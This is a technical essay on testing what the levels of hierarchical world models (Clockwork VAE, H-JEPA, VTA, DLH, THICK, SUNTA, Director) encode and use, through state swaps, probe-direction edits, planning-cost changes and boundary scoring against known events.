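A probe can recover a variable, such as the background, from a latent state even if none of the model's later predictions or plans depend on that variable. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the state and see what happens to the output. Few such experiments exist for hierarchical world models. One hid the input images from the top level of Clockwork VAE, and a more recent one changed the latent space in which H-JEPA's planner measures distance from the goal.

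### Why a decodable variable may go unused

Suppose one entry of a latent state records the colour of the floor, and every later part of the model gives that entry zero weight. A probe would recover the colour perfectly, but changing it would have no effect. Training usually discourages storing unused information, because the model can use its limited capacity for information that lowers the loss. H-JEPA is a partial exception, because SIGReg makes the encoder fill every direction of the latent state. Its predictor must also reproduce every entry of the next state, so it will use the floor's colour at least to predict the floor's colour, even though a good plan may not depend on it.

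A probe can also succeed by reading a correlated variable. In Pong, for example, the positions of the bat and ball are correlated, so a probe trained to find the bat may read the ball's position. An edit intended to move the bat would then move the predicted ball.

In a hierarchy, it also matters which part of the model is supposed to use the information. An upper-level state may affect the level below, the same level's next state, the decoded image or a planner, and a variable can affect one of these without affecting the others.

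The four interventions below support increasingly strong claims: that a level supplies some information, that it supplies a particular value, that the model reads this value along the direction the probe found, and that the level's content affects how well an agent acts. The last intervention measures behaviour most directly but gives the least evidence about which variable is responsible.

### Withholding observations from one level

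Saxena and colleagues trained Clockwork VAE on GQN Mazes, a set of videos in which a camera moves through two rooms with random wall and floor textures. They then showed eight frames of a new maze to the lower and middle levels only. The top level sampled its stochastic state from its prior, so it received no information from the images. (The usual 36 context frames were unnecessary because there was no top-level posterior to compute.)

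In the videos the model then generated, the camera and the nearby walls continued correctly from the context frames, but the textures were random. When all levels were informed, the model had kept the textures of both rooms for 200 frames. Saxena and colleagues therefore claim that the top level stores the textures.

The architecture did not guarantee this result, because the lower levels had received eight frames showing the correct textures and could have carried them forward. Either they did not store those textures, or the top level's random textures overrode them. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two, but in both cases the top level determines which textures appear.

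The maze experiment also distinguishes only the top level from the other two. When Saxena and colleagues reset the lower or middle level instead, they found that these two stored similar information, and they suggest that two levels may be enough for this dataset. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model separates slow content from fast content, but not that each of the three levels holds a different kind of content.

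The only evidence is sample videos, without measurements of how often the textures changed or how far the camera strayed. Probes on the level-1 states could measure both across a few hundred mazes, with several samples from the top-level prior for each maze. The results would support the conclusion if texture accuracy fell to chance while the camera error stayed about the same as in ordinary predictions.

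The main confound is that withholding information from one level gives the others an unfamiliar input. During training, the lower levels always received a top-level state based on the same video. A sample from the prior is at least a plausible state, whereas a vector of zeros might be unlike anything in training and spoil the whole image. Comparing several replacements helps check for this problem. In the study of the Atari world models IRIS and DIAMOND, Zhang tried replacing each of the 16 tokens that represent a frame in IRIS with zeros, an average token or a random token. The tokens' importance rankings were nearly the same under all three methods, with rank correlations above 0.92.

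This test does not carry over to H-JEPA's predictions, because its upper levels send nothing down to level 1 until the model plans.

### Swapping one level's state between episodes

When a level has no input, any texture that differs from the original counts as a success. A swap makes a more specific prediction, that the texture will come from a particular other video. For Clockwork VAE, the steps would be:

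1. Run the model on the first 36 frames of two videos, A and B.
2. Replace the whole top-level state for A, both deterministic and stochastic parts, with the one for B.
3. Continue A without further images, so that every level follows its prior.
4. Record whether the generated textures match A, B or neither, and whether the camera still follows A.

The 36 frames complete one top-level window, so B's state contains nothing from later frames.

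For a continuous variable, the researcher can repeat the swap for many pairs and fit

$$y_{\text{out}} = \alpha\, y_A + \beta\, y_B + c,$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the values the variable would have in the ordinary continuations of A and B, and $y_{\text{out}}$ is its value after the swap. If the swapped level supplies the variable, $\beta$ should be near 1 and $\alpha$ near 0. The reverse would mean that the other levels supply it, and two intermediate values would suggest that both contribute.

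Swapping a level's state transfers everything it contains, so it is hard to attribute the result to one variable. Two mazes with different textures probably have different layouts too, and the combined state may describe a camera inside a wall. A researcher with a simulator can avoid this by rendering the same maze and camera path with two sets of textures. Swapping states between two videos with the same textures is a useful control, because the textures should not change.

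A swap can also test whether a level ignores a variable, as selective abstraction implies it does. In H-JEPA's AntMaze tasks, the robot has a neutral pose in both the start and goal states. A researcher could replace the goal with one that has the robot in the same place but mid-stride. If level 2 has discarded the pose, plans that minimise the level-2 distance to the goal should hardly change, while plans that minimise the level-1 distance should change more. Neither this swap nor the maze one appears to have been published.

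### Editing a state along a probe's direction

The weights $w$ of a linear probe define a direction in which its estimate of a variable increases. Zhang used these directions to edit the internal states $h$ of IRIS, which predicts the tokens of the next frame with a ten-layer transformer. The edit is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w, \qquad \hat w = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

and Zhang measured how much it changed the predicted distribution over tokens, using the KL divergence. For layer 5 on Breakout, the correlation between the size of the shift, $|\alpha|$, and the divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle's position. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang does not report similar edits for DIAMOND.

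Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations and that they don't merely correlate with the game state. The correlations between shift size $\alpha$ and divergence are weak evidence for this. The divergence is zero when there is no shift and can never be negative, so for small effects it grows roughly as $\alpha^2$. If the shifts are evenly spaced from zero to some maximum, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15/16}$, or about 0.97. Almost any direction that affected the output, including a random one, could therefore produce the reported values. The experiment needs a control that uses random directions with the same shift lengths.

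The divergence also doesn't show how the prediction changed. If the model uses the ball's position, an edit that moves the probe's estimate 10 pixels to the right should move the ball about 10 pixels to the right in the next decoded frame and leave the paddle where it was.

Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle than on the ball, because the paddle edits had about 16 times the effect. However, a shift of $\alpha$ changes the probe's estimate by $\alpha\lVert w \rVert$, so the same $\alpha$ can move the estimate by a different number of pixels for each variable. Since the effect grows with the square of the shift, a shift that was effectively four times as large for the paddle would explain the whole difference. The probe direction for the ball is also less certain, because that probe was less accurate. Both effects were small compared with the effect of replacing the most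 important token, which covers part of the score and bricks. Replacing it produced a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens.

The probe's direction may also differ from the direction in which states move when the variable changes. Suppose a state has two entries, $h_1 = y + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $n$ is unrelated to $y$. The best probe for $y$ computes $h_1 - h_2$, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. But a change in $y$ alone moves only $h_1$. Shifting the state along $(1, -1)$ also changes $h_2$, and therefore $n$, so any effect on the output could come from $n$.

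A safer edit adds the average state at the new value of $y$ and subtracts the average state at the old value. In the example, this moves only $h_1$. It also works when the probe is an MLP, which has no single direction. In H-JEPA, the choice of edit may matter less for a linear probe, because SIGReg pushes the entries towards equal variance and no correlation. If SIGReg fully achieved this, the two edits would use the same direction.

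In Clockwork VAE, an edit to an upper level should take place at one of that level's ticks. The model then copies the edited state until the next tick, so a change to the wall texture should last for the whole interval. An edit that has no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the variable, because there may be a second copy elsewhere in the state or at another level. Zhang acknowledges that shifting a state along a single direction is a coarse intervention.

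### Changing only the space in which a plan is scored

Zhang and colleagues tested whether H-JEPA's upper levels help an agent act, while keeping the rest of the planner fixed. They planned with the level-1 predictor alone and no subgoals from above. For each sequence of actions, the predictor gives a final state $\hat z^{(1)}$, and the planner minimises its distance from the goal. They measured this distance either at level 1 or after passing both states through the upper encoders:

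$$C_1 = \lVert \hat z^{(1)} - g^{(1)} \rVert^2, \qquad C_k = \big\lVert E^{(k)}\big(\cdots E^{(2)}(\hat z^{(1)})\big) - g^{(k)} \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $g^{(k)}$ is the encoded goal at level $k$. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, averaged over three seeds with 50 tasks each. The last column is for the full planner, in which the upper levels also set subgoals.

| Environment | Model | Level-1 cost | Level-2 cost | Level-3 cost | Level-4 cost | Full planner |
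|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourRoomDistractors | 2 levels | 9.3 | 38.7 | | | 81.3 |
| | 3 levels | 43.3 | 65.3 | 71.3 | | 96.0 |
| | 4 levels | 68.7 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 80.0 |
| OGBench Cube | 2 levels | 24.0 | 13.3 | | | 47.3 |
| | 3 levels | 24.7 | 28.0 | 14.0 | | 60.0 |
| | 4 levels | 26.7 | 25.3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 55.3 |

With the two-level models, switching to the level-2 cost raised success from 9.3% to 38.7% on FourRoomDistractors and lowered it from 24.0% to 13.3% on Cube. On Push-T, the choice of cost made little difference (36.7% and 38.0% with two levels).

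On AntMaze, at least one upper-level cost did better than the level-1 cost at every depth. The level-3 cost gave a success rate of 22.0% with the three-level model and 21.3% with the four-level model, and the level-4 cost gave 26.7%. A separately trained LeWorldModel succeeded in 18.0% of trials. The full planner reached 39.3%, 73.3% and 63.3% with two, three and four levels, so a better cost alone provides only a small part of the benefit.

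Upper-level costs helped in the same environments where probes found selective abstraction. Zhang and colleagues say only that an upper-level cost does not necessarily improve planning. They do not conclude that selective abstraction alone caused the improvement.

That caution seems right. The largest gain, on two-level FourRoomDistractors, started from an unusually low figure. LeWorldModel reached a 40.7% success rate there with its own single-level cost, so the level-2 cost only brought the two-level model back to about that rate. With four levels, the level-1 cost already gave 68.7%, and the best upper-level cost added about three points, which is within the error.

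Losing the distractor does not obviously explain the gain either. The distractor moves independently of the agent, so its predicted position is the same for every plan. If the two dots contributed separately to the squared distance, the distractor would add the same amount to the cost of every plan and would not change which plan was best. Losing it could matter if level 1 mixes the two positions. Alternatively, the level-2 cost may help because level 2 represents the agent's position in a way that gives the planner a smoother path to the goal. In AntMaze, the robot's actions do move its legs, so dropping their pose could improve planning more directly.

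A more specific test would use a probe to decode the agent's position from the level-1 states and have the planner minimise the distance between the predicted and goal positions. If this worked as well as the level-2 cost, removing everything except position would be enough to explain the gain. Adding the distractor's decoded position, or the robot's pose in AntMaze, back into the cost would show whether that variable harms planning. Passing the states through an untrained upper encoder would control for the effect of any extra non-linear layer.

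The Cube results show that a level can retain information and still provide a poor planning cost. Probes recovered the cube's position and orientation about as well at level 2 as at level 1, yet planning with the level-2 cost was less successful. The cube may account for too little of the variance at level 2 to affect the distance much. Level 2 still appears useful for planning, because the full planner, which uses it to set subgoals, succeeded about twice as often as the level-1 planner (47.3% against 24.0%).

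Measuring the cost along expert trajectories would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues calculated how steadily the distance to the goal falls as an expert approaches it, using a rank correlation in which 1 means it falls at every step:

| Environment | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| FourRoomDistractors | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Push-T | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| OGBench Cube | 0.65 | 1.00 |

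Cube has the best score at level 2, although the level-2 cost nearly halved its planning success. An expert visits only sensible states, but a planner also searches through many others, and a cost that falls steadily along the expert's route may be low for useless states too.

### Upper-level predictions that decode well but control badly

The same gap between recorded and planned states can mislead someone who inspects decoded images. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) froze a trained LeWorldModel and added an upper level that predicts further ahead in the same latent space. The upper planner searches over compressed actions of 32 numbers each and passes its first predicted state down as a subgoal. On Push-T, with goals 50 steps away, this hierarchical planner succeeded in 38.7% of trials, compared with 52.7% for LeWorldModel alone.

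The upper level's predictions nevertheless looked good. Caselli and colleagues trained a decoder to turn latent states into images, then compared these with the true future frames. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, images decoded from predicted states scored 0.983, while those decoded from the true future states scored 0.991. They conclude that the poor control is more likely to come from planning, timing or the choice of subgoals than from a complete loss of visual information.

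The similarity score probably overstates the accuracy of the predictions. Much of a Push-T image is plain background, so a small error in the block's position barely lowers the score. Caselli and colleagues also trained the decoder partly on predicted states, with the true image as the target, so it could learn to correct regular errors. The scored predictions also used actions from recorded demonstrations. When the researchers instead decoded subgoals the planner had selected, the images were blurred and the objects poorly localised.

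They then replaced the planner's subgoals with encoded images from later in the demonstration. Success rose to 73.3%, so the lower level could often reach a good subgoal when it received one. This is a form of state swap, and the result indicates that the main problem was the planner's choice of subgoals.

The upper level's prediction errors suggest how the selection went wrong:

| Actions used | Error at first subgoal | Error at second subgoal |
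|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the demonstration | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Selected by the planner | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The search minimises the distance between the last prediction and the goal, which explains the very low error at the second subgoal. It has no comparable target for the first subgoal, which the lower level has to reach. The larger error there does not by itself show that the subgoal was bad, since the planner might have found a different route from the demonstrator's. But the blurred images and the result with replaced subgoals suggest that it usually had not found one.

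Restricting the search to small changes around compressed actions from the training data raised success to 48.7%. Success reached 64.0% when the agent also followed the planned subgoals in order without replanning the upper level. With goals 75 steps away, the restricted search raised success from 15.3% to 32.7%. LeWorldModel alone reached 18.0%, and following a fixed sequence of subgoals gave only 22.0%. Caselli and colleagues selected the best of several planner settings for each result, so these rates may be slightly optimistic. As with the learned planners for H-JEPA, success rose without any change to the world model.

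A study of an upper level should therefore probe the states that a planner selects as well as those encoded from recorded images. The values decoded from a selected subgoal can't be compared with true values, because the agent may never reach that subgoal. But a researcher can check whether the decoded values are possible, for example that the block and the agent don't overlap. A researcher can also check whether the selected state is much further from the nearest encoded training state than held-out states usually are.

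## Probing levels that update when something changes

The upper levels of Clockwork VAE and H-JEPA update at fixed intervals chosen before training. Events such as a door opening happen at irregular times, so some other models use the data to determine when an upper level should compute a new state. This is meant to make each slow state cover a natural stretch of experience, such as the walk along one corridor. The timing of the updates and the content of the state need separate tests, because a level could update at the right moments and still hold no useful information. Published measurements mostly concern the timing.

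A boundary is a frame at which the upper level computes a new state, and a segment is the run of frames from one boundary up to the next.

### How each model decides to update

Kim, Ahn and Bengio (2019), in *Variational Temporal Abstraction*, gave their two-level video model (VTA) a binary indicator $m_t$ that marks the last frame of a segment:

$$s^2_t = \begin{cases} s^2_{t-1} & \text{if } m_{t-1} = 0 \\ \text{a new state} & \text{if } m_{t-1} = 1. \end{cases}$$

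VTA uses a convolutional network that reads the whole video and infers all the segment boundaries at once. Its designers limited it to five segments per 20-frame training sequence, each at most 10 frames long (8 in a maze dataset). Without these limits, it failed to find sensible segments and turned into an ordinary RSSM, so the designers partly set its timescale.

Zakharov, Guo and Fountas (2022), in *Long-Horizon Video Prediction Using a Dynamic Latent Hierarchy*, give each level of their model (DLH) two priors. The static prior is the level's previous state, and the change prior is the new state it predicts. The level updates if its posterior $q$ is closer to the change prior:

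$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p_{\text{change}}] < \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p_{\text{static}}].$$

Suppose one entry of the old state is 0, its predicted value is 4 and every standard deviation is 1. A posterior with mean 3 is 4.5 nats from the static prior and 0.5 from the change prior, so the level updates. A posterior with mean −3 is also 4.5 nats from the static prior but 24.5 from the change prior, so the level does not update, although the entry has moved just as far. The rule can therefore miss changes that the model predicted badly. The lowest level updates at every frame, and a higher level can update only when the one below does.

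Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics*, add a context $c_t$ of 16 numbers to an RSSM. In their model, THICK, the context changes only when a learned gate opens:

$$c_t = \Lambda_t \odot \hat c_t + (1 - \Lambda_t) \odot c_{t-1}.$$

Here $\hat c_t$ is a proposed new context, and $\Lambda_t$ holds a gate value between 0 and 1 for each entry. The loss penalises every gate above zero by the same amount, so a change has to improve predictions enough to justify the penalty. According to *A Review of Mechanistic Models of Event Comprehension* (2024), the motivation for this kind of gate is that many hidden properties of the physical world stay constant for long periods. THICK's upper level learns to predict the situation just before the next context change. It has no memory of its own, so the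 context is the slow state to probe.

*SUNTA* (Iiyama, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) places boundaries at peaks in surprise, measured as the KL divergence between level 1's posterior and prior. It trains level 1 first and then freezes it, because an upper level that helped level 1 to predict would remove these peaks. When the model generates video without input images, it instead places boundaries where the upper level's prior doesn't match the posterior inferred from the model's own generated states.

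| Model | The upper level updates when | The slow state reads |
|---|---|---|
| VTA | A learned indicator marks the end of a segment | All earlier frames and the whole new segment |
| DLH | The posterior is closer to the predicted state than to the old one | The current image and the levels above |
| THICK | A learned gate opens | The previous context, stochastic state and action |
| SUNTA | Level 1's surprise peaks | The level-1 states in the segment |

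### Whether updates coincide with events

Kim and colleagues trained VTA on videos of two balls that change colour when they hit a wall. In the example pictures, new segments start at these moments, and in a 3D maze each hallway becomes one segment. The paper reports no boundary score and does not say how the examples were chosen. Because the bounce and the colour change happen together, the pictures cannot show which of them VTA responds to.

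The main illustration for DLH comes from one video of a person swinging their arms. Level 2 updates while the arms move and stops when they are still, and level 3 never updates. Zakharov and colleagues also counted updates on Moving Ball, a toy dataset in which a ball changes colour, and found that level 2 of a two-level model updated at 22% of frames.

They then added random colour changes, with a 10% chance at each frame. At frames where level 2 did not update, the average update probability it had predicted rose from 0.007 to 0.074. With a 30% chance of a colour change, it rose to 0.167. This suggests that level 2 follows colour, because they had changed only colour. But they compared the model's predicted updates with its inferred updates, and checked neither against the true colour changes.

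Gumbsch and colleagues compared updates with known events. They ran fully trained agents in MiniHack, a set of grid-based dungeon games, and picked out moments they considered crucial to the task. The table shows how often the context changed within one step of such a moment, averaged over seven trained models with 10 sequences each.

| Task | Crucial moment | Context changed |
|---|---|---|
| WaterCrossing-Ring | Just before picking up a ring | 97.1% |
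| KeyRoom | Just before picking up a key | 91.4% |
| WandOfDeath | Just before picking up a wand | 91.4% |
| EscapeRoom | Facing a boulder that blocks the way | 88.6% |

These percentages match 68, 64, 64 and 62 out of 70, so each sequence probably supplied one event.

Whether the scores are impressive depends on how often the context changes overall. If it changed at random with probability $p$ at each step, the chance of at least one change in a three-step window would be $1-(1-p)^3$, or 49% for $p = 0.2$. Random changes would match the reported scores only if they occurred at 52% to 69% of steps. Gumbsch and colleagues plot how often the context changes in each task but do not calculate a chance level from it.

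They also chose the strength of the sparsity penalty partly by inspecting the upper level's predictions, and KeyRoom and WandOfDeath were among the tasks they used for this. The other two tasks are therefore cleaner tests. (A forerunner without image input had already shown promise. Gumbsch, Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Developing hierarchical anticipations via neural network-based event segmentation*, reported that sparsely changing states followed the events in a simulated robot-arm task.)

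SUNTA has the most complete boundary scores. F1 combines precision, the share of detected boundaries that are real, with recall, the share of real boundaries that the model detects:

| Model | Bouncing Ball | 3D Maze |
|---|---|---|
| VTA | 0.639 | 0.577 |
| VPR | 0.467 | 0.174 |
| LOVE | 0.276 | 0.159 |
| SUNTA | 0.984 | 0.992 |

VPR, from *Variational Predictive Routing with Nested Subjective Timescales* (2021), updates when it detects a change in its features. LOVE is a version of VTA with an added compression objective. The scores are averages over three seeds. Iiyama and colleagues don't report a tolerance for near misses or a score for random boundaries, so it is hard to tell whether a score such as 0.467 is better than chance. SUNTA's scores are probably too high to be due to chance unless the tolerance was very wide.

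SUNTA's F1 stayed at 0.994 or above on both datasets over a sixfold range of peak thresholds, but fell to about 0.71 on Bouncing Ball at the extremes tested. VTA was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its settings limited segments to 15 frames, so any longer gap between events would have forced it to add a false boundary.

### What the slow states appear to contain

None of these papers reports a probe on the slow state. Zakharov and colleagues come closest to testing its content, by resampling one level of DLH while holding the others fixed. On Moving MNIST, resampling level 3 changed the digits and their style, resampling level 2 changed their position, and resampling level 1 produced slight variations. In mazes, resampling level 3 moved the viewer to other parts of the maze, and resampling level 1 slightly changed the viewing angle. These interventions are informative, but their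 results are presented only as images, without measurements.

The Moving MNIST result also shows that an upper level need not be slow. The digits move at every frame, so a level that tracks their position has to update often. With a flexible clock, researchers should measure and report each level's update rate before calling the level slow.

Kim and colleagues used only VTA's upper level to imagine routes to a goal in the maze. Agents using VTA reached goals faster than agents using an RSSM with the same computing budget. The agent chose routes by comparing the imagined states with a small map of the goal's surroundings, so those states must have contained some information about location. However, the model had received the same kind of map of its own surroundings throughout training, and a separate objective pulled the map's features towards the model's state. The states may contain location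 because of this extra training, not because VTA discovered it as a slow variable.

The evidence for SUNTA comes from prediction. In its Bouncing Ball videos, the colour after each bounce depends on the colour six bounces earlier. After 50 frames of context, SUNTA predicted the next 250 accurately, while every baseline's predictions degraded within 10 frames. The upper level's surprise also stayed close to zero after the first six bounces. Such predictions would be difficult without storing the recent colours. A version with the same architecture but fixed 10-frame segments did little better than a single-level RSSM.

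SUNTA's slow state probably also holds fast detail. Training requires the upper level to reconstruct every level-1 state in a segment, much as the upper level in Schiewer and colleagues' two-level RSSM must reconstruct the last state of each chunk. Between bounces, a starting position and velocity would be enough for that reconstruction, as with Clockwork VAE's drifting digits. A probe on the upper level may therefore recover position about as well as colour. If so, SUNTA would have good boundaries without selective abstraction.

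THICK's published figures show when the context changes and what the upper level predicts, but not what the context contains. The context does not need to store what the current image shows, because the stochastic state already supplies it. Whether the agent has picked up the key would be a better probe target because, like the colour of the ball under the pot lid, it is hidden from the current view.

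### Scoring boundaries against known events

To score boundaries, a researcher lists the true events from the simulator's log, sets a tolerance and pairs each event with at most one update, because one event can set off several. Gumbsch and colleagues note that THICK's context sometimes changes for several steps in a row when the robot touches an object.

Consider an invented 100-frame episode with five events, at frames 12, 30, 47, 68 and 85. The upper level updates eight times, at frames 13, 20, 30, 31, 46, 60, 69 and 92. With a tolerance of one frame, four updates match an event, one is a repeat (frame 31) and three match nothing. Precision is 4/8 = 0.5, recall is 4/5 = 0.8, and

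$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{\text{updates} + \text{events}} = \frac{2 \times 4}{8 + 5} = 0.62.$$

For comparison, the researcher can scatter eight updates at random over the same 100 frames, many times over:

| Tolerance | Model's recall | Average recall of random updates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact frame | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| ±1 frame | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| ±5 frames | 0.80 | 0.62 |

At a tolerance of one frame, only about 0.5% of random placements match four or more events, so the timing is unlikely to be luck. At five frames, the model's recall is the same but barely above chance. It is best to fix the tolerance in advance and report the score for random placements alongside the model's.

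Requiring an exact match can be too strict, because the timing of updates differs between models. SUNTA compares each image with its prediction, so a surprising image at frame 20 can start a segment at frame 20. THICK's context at frame 20 depends only on the state and action from frame 19, so it cannot respond to an event at frame 20 until frame 21 unless the action reveals the event. VTA's indicator marks the frame before the new state. Allowing one frame of error covers these differences, as does shifting all of a model's updates by a known amount.

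Uniformly random updates are also a fairly easy baseline to beat, because events and updates both tend to be spaced apart. Taking the update times from other episodes of the same task, much like swapping probe targets between episodes, preserves this spacing and the typical timing of updates. If an agent always reaches the key at about frame 30, the swapped updates will match that event too.

Measuring precision requires a complete list of events, although measuring recall does not. For example, THICK's context changes when the agent explores a new area as well as when it picks up an item, so scoring it against item pickups alone would count the exploration updates as errors. Updates that a model infers from images should be scored separately from those it predicts when generating video, since VTA, DLH and SUNTA each use one rule for inference and another for generation.

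### One row per segment

VTA and THICK copy the state between boundaries, so the fixed-clock rule of one row per computed state becomes one row per segment. In the invented episode, eight updates make nine segments, and the episode's end cuts the last one short. With one row per frame, the longest segment would supply 23 rows and the shortest one. DLH also copies states exactly at levels above the first one that infers no change, but that first level appears to compute a fresh posterior, which training only pulls towards the old state. The researcher can check how far this posterior drifts within a segment.

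Each row can have three targets: the variable's value at the start of the segment, at its end and at the next boundary. The table below gives invented scores, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), for a model of a bouncing ball that changes colour at each boundary. The baseline predicts each target from the variable's true value at the start of the segment.

| Target | Position, slow state | Position, baseline | Colour, slow state | Colour, baseline |
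|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of segment | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| End of segment | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next boundary | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

A probe recovers the ball's final position much better from the slow state than from the ball's starting position, so the slow state holds information about the path. This would be evidence of prediction in THICK, where the context is computed only from the past, but not in VTA or SUNTA, where the state is computed from the whole segment. The score of 0.1 for the next colour suggests that this invented state lacks the colour history, since a state that held the last six colours could determine the next one in SUNTA's version of the task.

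THICK's upper level can be tested more directly because it outputs a predicted stochastic state for the frame just before the next context change. A probe fitted to ordinary stochastic states at such frames can decode a variable from this prediction. The target is the variable's value at that frame, not at the boundary. The upper level also predicts how many steps remain until the change, which can be checked without a probe.

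The elapsed-time baseline should also include the segment's number. If an agent always finds a key and then opens a door, it will nearly always have the key when its third segment begins, whatever the slow state contains.

Two trained models will also divide the same video differently, so their probes would have different rows. To compare them, the researcher can score both at the true events, using each model's state a few frames after each one. The same applies to repeated runs of THICK, whose gates involve some randomness. An occasional change with no visible cause may be a gate opening at random.

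### When the trigger is also the target

Suppose a change of colour triggers every update, and the slow state stores both colour and position exactly at each boundary. A probe fitted to every frame would still recover colour better than position, which would look like selective abstraction, as it does with a fixed clock. Here the update rule guarantees the difference, because colour never changes between updates and position does. Fitting the probe to one row per segment avoids the problem.

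Boundary scores can be circular in a similar way. In SUNTA's Bouncing Ball data, the ball's motion is easy to predict from one frame to the next, but its next colour depends on bounces that level 1 does not remember. Colour changes are therefore the main source of surprise at level 1, and the score also treats them as the true boundaries. The F1 of 0.984 shows that level 1 learned the motion and that the peak detector works, but it is much weaker evidence that surprise picks out meaningful events in general. Iiyama and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs clear peaks, which uniformly unpredictable surroundings might not provide.

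A harder dataset would separate surprise from importance. It could include a lamp that flashes at random and affects nothing, and a door that opens on a regular schedule and changes where the agent can go. SUNTA would probably place boundaries at the flashes and, if level 1 can learn the door's schedule, none when the door opens.

One remedy is to probe for something other than the trigger. For the bouncing ball, the colour three bounces ago would be a better test of the upper level than the current colour, which every frame shows. Another check is to keep the model's boundaries but replace the slow state with the average of the level-1 states in each segment. If probes do equally well on the average, the boundaries account for the result and the learned slow state adds nothing that the probes can detect.

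A researcher with a simulator can also alter the suspected trigger by rendering the same bounces twice, once with the usual colour changes and once with the ball keeping its colour at a single bounce. If the update at that bounce disappears, the model was responding to the colour change. If the update remains, the bounce alone was enough to cause it.

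## Probing a manager's subgoals

An agent can also work at two speeds without a slow level in its world model. In Director (Hafner and colleagues), the world model runs at a single rate, but the manager sets a goal that stays fixed for eight steps while a low-level policy, the worker, chooses actions to reach it. The goal lies in the same latent space as ordinary states, so a probe can decode a goal as easily as a state. However, this shows only what the goal contains. Further tests must establish which of those contents the manager selected and whether they affect what the agent does.

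### How Director sets and pursues goals

Director has four parts, which all train at the same time:

1. The world model is an ordinary RSSM, whose states are vectors of 1,024 numbers.
2. The goal autoencoder compresses a state into a short code and decodes the code into an approximation of the state. A code consists of eight choices, each among eight values. The autoencoder trains on states from past experience, and its loss does not change the world model.
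3. The manager receives the current state every eight steps and outputs probabilities for each of the eight choices. The agent samples a code $z$ from these probabilities, and the goal decoder turns it into a goal $g$ of 1,024 numbers.
4. The worker receives the current state and the goal at every step and outputs an action. Its reward measures how closely the next state matches the goal.

There are $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, possible codes, so a goal can convey at most 24 bits. A location on a 64 by 64 grid would take 12 of them, and eight joint angles, each recorded to one of eight levels, would take all 24. The autoencoder therefore has to discard some information about the state. Because it minimises squared error over the whole state, it will tend to keep whatever accounts for most of the variance. If goals lack the pose of a robot's legs, the cause may be this compression rather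 than the manager.

The compression makes the manager's task easier. When Hafner and colleagues had the manager output all 1,024 numbers directly, the agent still worked in some environments but failed in those with sparser rewards.

The worker's reward is

$$r_t = \frac{g^\top s_{t+1}}{m^2}, \qquad m = \max\big(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert s_{t+1}\rVert\big).$$

A state identical to the goal earns 1, and a state that points in the same direction but is half as long earns 0.5. The manager's reward is the task reward plus a small bonus for reaching states that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, which encourages exploration.

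In the standard version of Director, the worker gets no reward from the task. Director still learned to solve four mazes in which a four-legged robot has only a first-person camera and body sensors, and earns a reward only at one fixed place. The worker could hardly have done this unless the manager's goals guided it. This is good indirect evidence that the goals matter, but it does not show what in them matters.

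### Slow timing and slow content

A held goal resembles an upper state that Clockwork VAE copies between ticks. But unlike Clockwork VAE's upper levels, the manager has no memory or prediction loss. It computes each goal from the current state, without receiving the previous goal, so the design does little to favour slow variables.

Eight steps is also a short time. The maze robot runs at 50 steps per second, so each goal lasts 0.16 seconds and a 3,000-step episode contains 375 goals. To cross the maze, the robot probably needs many similar goals in a row. The manager can provide them because it can choose goals much further than eight steps away. Hafner and colleagues report that it often learns to choose the most distant goals the worker can achieve, but they do not say how distant these are.

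A researcher could decode the location from each of the 375 goals and calculate the autocorrelation of location between consecutive goals. A high value would mean that the content of the goals changes slowly, not just that the manager sets them at intervals.

### What the decoded goals show

Since a goal has the same format as a state, the world model's image decoder can draw it. Hafner and colleagues present such pictures next to what the agent observed at the time:

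| Environment | What the decoded goals show |
|---|---|
| Ant Maze | A purple wall in the middle of the maze, then the reward object, then the brown wall behind it |
| DMLab (a first-person 3D maze) | The teleport animation that plays whenever the agent collects a reward |
| Crafter (a survival game) | An inventory with more wood, stone and tools; a cave; at nightfall, a cave or small island to hide in |
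| Walker (a two-legged robot) | A forward-leaning pose with both feet off the ground, and a shifted floor pattern |
| Pong | A higher score |

The inventory in Crafter and the score in Pong change slowly, but the teleport animation in DMLab is brief, so a goal that stays fixed for a while can evidently depict something that lasts only a moment.

Hafner and colleagues interpret the Walker goals as leaving out the detail of leg movement. Yet the decoded image shows legs in a particular pose, and a probe would probably recover a pose from the goal. The goals may instead leave out the step-by-step progress of the gait, with the worker supplying the movements in between. A researcher could check this by comparing how much the decoded pose varies between goals with how much the robot's actual pose varies.

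The pictures come from selected episodes, and the paper does not report how often goals look like this or how often the agent reaches them. Hafner and colleagues point out that goals can also contain velocities, which the pictures do not show, and think the Walker goals likely include a high forward speed. A velocity probe would test this directly. The image decoder was trained on ordinary states, so it might produce a normal-looking scene from a goal that does not correspond to any real state.

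Some of what a picture shows may have little effect on the worker. In a balloon-collecting task in DMLab, the worker reached the balloons shown in its goals whatever the wall textures were. A probe could well recover the wall texture from those goals, even though the worker could not change the walls and apparently succeeded without matching the texture.

A goal is a complete state, so it contains a value for every variable the state encodes. Hafner and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest masks that would let the manager specify only the relevant parts. Without such masks, finding a variable in a goal is not evidence that the manager selected it.

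### Measuring what the manager selects

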